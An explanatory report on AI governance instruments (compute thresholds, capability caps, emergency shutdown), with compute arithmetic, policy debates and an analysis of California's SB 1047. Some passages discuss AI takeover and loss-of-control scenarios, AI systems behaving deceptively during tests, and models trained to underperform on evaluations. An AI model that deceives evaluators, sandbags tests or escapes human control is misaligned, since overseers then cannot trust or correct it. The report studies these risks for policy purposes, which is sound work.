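# Compute thresholds, capability caps and emergency shutdown in AI governance, and the risks they target

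## What the three instruments are and how computing power is measured

Governments use or propose three instruments to govern the most capable AI systems. A *compute threshold* is a set amount of computing power, and legal duties begin when training a model uses more than that amount. A *capability cap* is a rule that bans building, keeping or releasing a system that can do a named thing, or allows this only under stated conditions. An *emergency shutdown* means quickly stopping or restricting a running AI system because it is causing or threatening serious harm. The instruments apply mostly to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws define frontier models by compute, cost or both.

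The three instruments apply at different stages of a model's development and use. A compute threshold can apply before or during a training run, because the developer can calculate the run's computing power from its plans. A capability cap depends on knowing what a system can do, which requires a forecast before the system is built or tests before its release. An emergency shutdown comes last, when a system is running and someone has noticed a problem.

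Suppose a company plans a training run large enough to cross a compute threshold, so it has to notify a regulator and test the model. The tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, so a capability cap forbids release until safeguards block that use. Months after release, intruders use the model to break into hospital networks, and an authority orders the company to suspend the service. The cap and the suspension order each relied on evidence that was not available at the previous step.

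A threshold triggers duties but does not itself forbid anything. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The company may still train and sell the model. A *compute ceiling*, by contrast, is an amount or share of compute that nobody may exceed. Heim and Koessler argue that the less accurately a measure indicates danger, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties tied to it should be. They therefore accept compute as a trigger for notification and testing. A ceiling is harder to justify on their reasoning, because it uses the same crude measure to stop a project outright.

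### Four kinds of risk

The harms fall into four kinds. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by attacking a power grid or acquiring a biological weapon. A *malfunction* occurs when a system fails or behaves in a way that neither its developer nor its user wanted, as when a program that ranks job applicants marks down qualified women. *Loss of control* occurs when people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. *Slow social harm* builds up through ordinary use by many people and can't be traced to a single event. Examples are a gradual loss of trust in what people read and hiring tools that put the same groups at a disadvantage year after year. The kinds overlap, since a malfunction such as a biased ranking is also a slow social harm when it is repeated across an economy.

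The instruments do not suit all four risks equally. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds only for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. For bias and discrimination in hiring, education or public services, they favour rules on the application itself, regardless of the model's size. For copyright and privacy, they favour rules on every general-purpose model. They think most requirements in a full legal framework should not depend on training compute. Shutdown has a different limitation, because someone must be able to tell at a particular moment that harm is happening, and this may never be possible with slow social harm.

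### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that a regulator or company can set. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as give working instructions for a biological weapon, and marks the point at which further safety measures become necessary. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and amount of harm. It might require that a system not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

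Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

In principle a risk threshold is the best of the three, because it concerns the harm itself. It also lets a regulator compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and makes it harder for a company to decide in hindsight that the risk it took was acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, and a company that has to stay below a number has a reason to produce low estimates. Capability is easier to test than risk, but it leaves out how many malicious people have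 access to the model and how well society can defend itself. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure and the least directly related to harm.

Koessler and colleagues therefore give each measure a separate job. Compute is a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. Capability triggers safety measures, up to and including a pause. Risk thresholds are used indirectly, to help set the capability thresholds. To do this, a regulator or company decides how much risk is tolerable, traces how a model could cause harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. Koessler and colleagues add that companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

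A capability cap turns a capability threshold into a rule about which AI systems may exist or be sold. In the version Koessler and colleagues describe, a developer above the threshold may proceed once adequate safeguards are in place, so the threshold is in effect a conditional cap. An absolute cap applies whatever the safeguards, so an error in the test or in the choice of ability has worse consequences.

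### Parameters, tokens and operations

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to produce a model, whereas chip speed is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip speed to how fast the car goes. An Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed.

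For a language model, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens give a good estimate of the total. *Parameters* are the numerical values that training adjusts. *Tokens* are the pieces, usually words or parts of words, into which developers split the training text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

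Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual rule from this procedure. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. Working backwards from the error, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, so four more. Hence

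training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the computation that relates each token to the others in its passage, which grows with passage length. These omissions hardly matter for a threshold expressed in powers of ten.

Under this rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Meta's figure.

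The parameter count in the formula must include only the parameters that process each token. Meta's model is *dense*, so every parameter counts. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a fraction of the network, and only that active fraction counts. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates the compute of several models, lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total, 13 billion active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

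*Inference compute*, the operations used when a finished model is run to answer or act, can be calculated in the same way. Running the model involves only the prediction, so it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of its training compute. But once it has processed 45 trillion tokens, three times its training text, running it has used as much compute as training it did. A threshold on training compute doesn't count inference compute, which can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for a system with very many users, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

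### Chips, days and dollars

Converting operations into time requires the speed of the chips and the share of that speed a real run achieves, called the *utilisation*. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 that developers still rent in large numbers, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No run sustains this peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates a utilisation of 49% for an earlier Meta model, LLaMA 65B, which ran for about 21 days on 2,048 A100 chips. For a larger cluster, 40% is a fair working assumption.

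Ten thousand H100 chips at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. That takes nearly 7 million chip-hours, and the cost depends on the hourly rent per chip.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are a poor guide to what a large developer pays, because most capacity is rented under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. The calculation below uses the $2.74 rate.

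| Training compute | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Time on 10,000 H100s | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 29 days | $19 million |
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP (worked example) | 25 million | 104 days | $69 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 289 days | $190 million |

These figures are rough, and other reasonable assumptions change them considerably. Heim and Koessler put 10^25 operations at about $7 million, using a rent of $1.80 that they call optimistic. Their total also implies that each chip delivers about 70% of its 16-bit peak. At 40%, the same rent would give $12.5 million. None of these figures includes salaries or the experiments before the final run. A legal definition based on cost therefore has to specify which prices and expenses count, whereas the number of operations does not depend on market prices.

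A cloud company can also estimate a customer's training compute from how many chips the customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler count this among the main advantages of compute for regulators. Another they give is that developers plan large runs carefully, so they know the figure in advance.

### Why more compute has tended to bring more capability

Developers pay for larger runs because these have generally produced better models. Pistillo and colleagues record that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The relationship between compute and model performance is described by a *scaling law*. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When model size and the amount of text were well balanced, loss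 was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. Predicting text well across mathematics, program code and chemistry requires a model to learn a good deal about how those subjects work, and even small reductions in loss have tended to come with visible gains in ability. The law is an empirical fit without a proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local model whose slope can change from one regime to another, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually establish it while holding the model's design and training data fixed. Particular abilities can also appear to jump, or get worse for a while, as loss declines smoothly. Heim and Koessler describe compute as correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability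 with risk, and they regard each correlation as imperfect.

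## Choosing the risk to aim at: present harms or future capabilities

A government that adopts any of the three instruments assumes something about where danger comes from, and specialists disagree about this. Some think regulation should deal with products already on sale and the companies that sell them, while others expect the worst harm from systems that nobody has built yet. The disagreement affects which instrument to choose, because each one works only if the danger has certain features.

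A compute threshold is useful only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. It can still work if some models above it are harmless, but dangerous models below it must be rare, because they are exempt from the duties it triggers.

A capability cap works only if people can name the dangerous ability before a system has it and recognise it when it appears. The ability to give instructions for making a pathogen is fairly easy to name, but voter manipulation is harder because it is difficult to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. People also don't test for abilities they haven't anticipated.

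An emergency shutdown works only if someone notices the harm in time, the system runs on machines that the company or authority can reach, and stopping the system stops the harm. A chatbot on its developer's own servers can be reached, but an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot, because copies may be running on thousands of private computers. If a model has already helped someone steal a hospital's patient records, switching it off does not recover them.

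### Harm from systems already in use

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed it. Three days later, four researchers who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the harms of AI are already here and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems.

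They listed three harms that the letter left out. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build their products. Synthetic media spread, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of information. Power is becoming concentrated among a few people, which worsens social inequality. They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", because the phrase shifts responsibility from a system's builders to the system.

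The rules they asked for do not depend on a model's size or its possible future capabilities. They want people to always know when they are seeing synthetic media, and they want companies to document their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also want a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and those who filter disturbing model outputs for a living. A compute threshold could be used to decide who must provide documentation, but it would exempt every smaller developer. A shutdown power would do little to address their concerns, since underpaid labour and concentrated wealth would remain after a server was turned off.

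The reply makes a strong case that regulators have work to do now, but a much weaker one against worrying about future risk. Gebru and colleagues call that risk hypothetical and attribute concern about it to *longtermism*, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. But a person can reject longtermism and still worry about a catastrophe that would kill people alive today.

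### Danger from coming systems

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed the pause letter. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that AI systems could escape human control as they advance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper that Bengio led, justifies concentrating on this danger by arguing that an unlikely but very severe event can be just as worrying as a likely one, though people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic. Loss of control could lead to human extinction, and opinions on its probability vary.

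In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published the shorter and more demanding *Statement on Superintelligence*. It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the institute's press release, the prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support. A regulator would have to apply this capability cap on the basis of a forecast alone. The signatories also leave open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

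Paul Christiano has the shortest timescale of the people discussed here. He heads the Alignment Research Center and was previously head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk at about 50% if developers go as fast as they can. Days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance that developers will have superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they do not slow down.

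Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A shutdown order would fail after such a takeover, and Christiano doubts that one would come in time. In the Patel interview he said that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice when things begin to go wrong, and that a developer who held back a dangerous system might well have it, or the techniques behind it, stolen. He therefore prefers measures that slow development beforehand. His figures are expert judgement, since there are no past cases from which to derive them.

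### Spreading defences instead of restricting models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think restricting models is mostly the wrong approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that governments should invest in *resilience*, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful models, bans on open-weight releases and other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands.

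Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument about misuse applies directly to capability caps. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password might use a model to collect personal details from social media, pick a target and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A cap on the ability would ban ordinary email writing, and a safeguard inside the model would lack the information needed to distinguish a criminal from a marketing department. The defences that work are mail filters, browser protections and staff training, which apply after the email is sent. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise prefer to control access to dangerous materials and equipment.

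The argument is convincing for email fraud, where a filter that stops 99% of fraudulent messages is a success. It is less convincing for pathogens, because a screening system for synthetic DNA may be a failure if it lets even one dangerous order through.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck for inspectors to watch, unlike nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. The core techniques of AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and would end up deciding which research people may publish. A single technical advance that made training cheap could undo all these restrictions, leaving a country that had relied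 on them with weak defences.

They do accept that a delay of a few months can help by giving defenders time to prepare, and they consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure. How "extraordinary" an intervention is, in their sense, depends on whether it restricts people because of harm that has not yet occurred, puts the burden on someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses the ordinary lawmaking process. A legislature's compute threshold for notification is fairly ordinary by these criteria. A cap on releasing models meets the first two criteria even if a parliament enacts it. A shutdown order in response to harm already under way does not meet the first, but it meets the third if a president issues it by decree.

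Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about loss of control on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a company would not hand important decisions to a system that had failed at minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. They acknowledge that some systems already behave deceptively during tests, but they treat this as an engineering problem and add that advances in AI also help people detect deception.

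Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think advanced AI could be dangerous before it is widely adopted. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. In the interview with Patel, Christiano argued that even a system still inside the data centre where it was trained could be so capable that humans would have little chance of controlling it. If he is right, the gradual testing that Narayanan and Kapoor count on would begin too late, because outside customers would not yet have the system. Resilience would be the better investment if, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, small failures would expose a dangerous system long before it could do great damage.

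A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their case against restriction does not extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

### Where present and future harm meet

Several philosophers and AI researchers deny that the two kinds of harm can be cleanly separated. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is a sudden large event, typically the act of a superintelligent system. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years until a shock causes them to collapse.

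She illustrates the second with a scenario set around 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and years of deepfakes have destroyed people's trust in what they read. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Automated trading had already made markets unstable, and they now collapse. Divided publics reject attempts to restore order, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this scenario, the harms that Gebru and colleagues describe are early stages of the catastrophe that Bengio fears.

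Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The example shows that shocks travel fast, but most economies recovered from the pandemic, and her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse.

For decisive risk, she wants central control like that over nuclear weapons, including international monitoring and an emergency response. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. A compute threshold or a shutdown power fits the central part of this scheme, but neither would detect that several tolerable harms in different sectors were adding up to an intolerable one.

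In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how competition could lead institutions to hand control to AI little by little, without any attack or malfunction. They match this path to a category in earlier work by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. A company that automates its decisions acts faster than its rivals, and automated companies prefer to trade with one another, so companies that keep humans in charge lose business. Eventually, an economy could run without people and stop providing for them. Each system may do just what its buyer wanted, so there is never an obvious moment to order a shutdown, and the longer people wait, the more of them depend on the machines they would have to turn off.

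Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2019 argument by Christiano, made seven years before his Toronto lectures. At the time, he thought sudden disempowerment was unlikely and expected a slow catastrophe as AI made people better at getting whatever they could measure.

The gradual accounts have critics too. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is questionable because a society whose markets and institutions are failing may stop paying for ever larger training runs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh that slow social damage deserves more attention than a sudden takeover. But they attribute the damage to ordinary commercial behaviour, whereas her scenario requires cyberattackers, and they doubt that it would end civilisation.

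### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Gebru and colleagues called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. These are claims about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least some of them.

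Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through a commercial survey platform, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

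Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions: one group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be, though not every study included all three questions.

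If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the extinction headlines should rate those harms lower. The table gives the effect of those headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

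| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
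| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. This difference did not appear in the larger third study. Every group in that study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

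This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make people care less about biased algorithms, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on loss of control has a month less for hiring software. Research funders with fixed budgets face the same trade-off. The experiment also measured reactions to only a handful of headlines, whereas lobbyists, advisers and well-funded institutes try to influence politicians for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes said in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come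 at the expense of present problems.

Settling the matter for legislators would require comparing hearings, staff time, spending and enacted laws before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and allowing for everything else that changed. Some evidence suggests that extinction is a poor way to gain public attention in any case. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk performed worst in every demographic group.

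### An expected-loss comparison

An expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In Kasirzadeh's medical example, if a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice, and wrong advice leads to an average claim of $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000 per consultation. The same arithmetic can be used to compare a programme against present harms with one against a future catastrophe.

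Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two programmes for the coming year. The first enforces rules on AI products already in use. Assume that these products do harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths a year worldwide and that the programme prevents a fifth of it, which saves 20,000 lives. The second programme uses thresholds and caps to prevent an AI takeover. Assume that a takeover would kill one billion people and that the programme cuts its probability by one hundredth of whatever that probability is, for instance from 10% to 9.9%. All of these inputs are invented for the example. If p is the probability of a takeover in the coming year, then

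lives saved by the second programme = p × 1 billion × 0.01 = p × 10 million.

The two programmes are equal when p is 0.2%.

| Probability of takeover in the year | Where the figure comes from | Lives saved by the second programme | Compared with the first programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Christiano's estimate | 1,000,000 | 50 times as many |
| 1% | The figure Christiano thinks too low | 100,000 | 5 times as many |
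| 0.1% | A 5% risk spread evenly over 50 years | 10,000 | half as many |
| 0 | No real risk of takeover | 0 | none |

The 5% in the third row comes from an older survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi cite. The median respondent gave that probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Spreading the 5% over 50 years is another assumption. If it were spread over the next ten years instead, p would be 0.5% and the second programme would be the better choice.

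The answer depends most on the probability, because informed people disagree about it more than any other input. Doubling the estimate of present harm only moves the break-even point from 0.2% to 0.4%, while the probabilities in the table range from 10% down to zero. Severity also matters. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, the break-even point would fall to 0.025%, and if the calculation included everyone who might have lived in later centuries, almost any probability above zero would favour the second programme. Gebru and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning. The title of *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, expresses the opposite view, that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously.

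Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation itself, because AI takeover has no past cases and no precise model from which to derive a probability. An insurer can price a car policy from records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI takeover can only report personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk *speculative*, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question.

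They also think that restricting models could make a catastrophe more likely, by concentrating power and leaving society with weak defences. In the example, a programme that raised the probability by one hundredth instead of lowering it would cause a million expected deaths at Christiano's 10%. So people who accept his figure have the most reason to check that a restriction would not increase the risk.

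A regulator who refuses to estimate the probability must still choose what to fund. On the inputs above, a regulator who funds only the first programme is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help whichever view is right, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. This approach works for cheap measures, but it gives no guidance on a costly one that helps only if one side is right, such as a ban on training beyond a certain scale.

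Another weakness of the example, in light of Kasirzadeh's argument, is that it treats the two harms as separate. If biased systems and disinformation make a society less able to survive a shock, the first programme also lowers the risk of catastrophe. With p at 1%, the expected loss from a takeover is ten million lives. If the first programme reduced that loss by 0.2%, it would save another 20,000 lives and double its value.

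### California's SB 1047

In 2024 these disagreements all arose over one California bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which contained all three instruments. The Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill's duties applied to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Because both conditions had to hold, a model of that size would no longer have been covered if computing became cheap enough. The bill also covered a version of such a model that someone had trained further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The Legislature was aiming at future models. Supporters of the bill, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed*, described models above the main threshold as substantially more powerful than any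 then in existence.

Under the bill's conditional cap, a developer could not release a covered model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included losses on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. The definition did not include discrimination, deepfakes or lost jobs. The bill left each developer to work out which abilities could lead to a critical harm.

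Before training began, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy and modified version under the developer's control. It had to document in detail the conditions under which it would do this. When it shut a model down, it had to consider whether that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The words "controlled by a developer" limited the shutdown duty considerably, because once a company had published a model's parameters, the duty did not cover copies on other people's computers.

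In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems.

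These objections call for different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models and select them by testing what they can do. If the danger depends on the context of use, a law should regulate the hospital, bank or employer that uses the system, as Gebru and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor would each partly prefer. Rules on use work well for a biased hiring tool, because the employer is easy to find and can change its practice, but they are poorly suited to most of the harms in SB 1047. A person planning to attack a power grid would not tell a regulator, and a model might act without supervision inside its developer's data centre before any customer has it.

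Supporters also thought that Newsom exaggerated the burden. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the bill, which also provided for yearly outside audits and could block a release. But Mowshowitz had a point about basic functions, because the duties applied to the whole model, and a model that drafts shopping lists may also be able to write an attack program.

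Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the fight over SB 1047 showed why justification matters. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but many others, they report, thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority on the basis of premises they did not share. The episode is also a small piece of evidence on whether concern about catastrophe distracts legislators from present harms. It had not stopped California's legislators from dealing with them, since Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. But this does not show how many more such bills they would have passed without SB 1047.

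Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also insisted that any law be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. Evidence about a harm that has not yet happened has to come from tests and forecasts, and a state needs a way to decide which models to test.

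## Setting a compute threshold

Governments that want to examine the riskiest models mostly identify them by training compute. Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide what the threshold is for, what number to use, whether to change that number as models grow, whether to add a test of cost or revenue, and which duties the threshold should trigger.

### What the threshold is for

Heim and Koessler say a compute threshold should help regulators identify models that might cause large-scale harm and make the developers of those models put money and effort into understanding the risk. They call the threshold an initial filter, and regulators in other fields use similar ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least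 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

A filter has to be inexpensive and work early. Training compute meets both requirements because developers know it in advance and cloud providers can check it. Developers can then protect a large model against theft during training. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, since a company can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

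Tests of what a model can do track its danger more closely than compute does, but they come later and are less reliable. A model can fail a test and still have the ability, because small changes in the wording of a question can produce very different answers. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to choose which models to test, and use the test results to choose the safeguards. They make an exception for precautions such as strong security, which a regulator may require based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show that the model is harmless.

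### Which number

In mid-2024, the most capable models had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, and Heim and Koessler describe three places a regulator could have set a threshold. A threshold above that range would apply only to future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A threshold within the range would also cover the best existing models, so a government could check what their developers said about them. A threshold below the range would leave a margin of safety but burden many developers whose models later turned out to be harmless.

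President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the general threshold at 10^26 operations, which was above the frontier. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute. The EU chose 10^25. As of July 2024, the officially reported compute of one model available in Europe, Inflection-2, exceeded the EU threshold, and outside estimates put several others above it, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

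Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, for example by training it further on selected tasks. According to Heim and Koessler, such improvements can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They advise regulators choosing a threshold to judge the finished product, such as ChatGPT, rather than the bare model behind it. A regulator could also set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for improvements nobody has invented yet.

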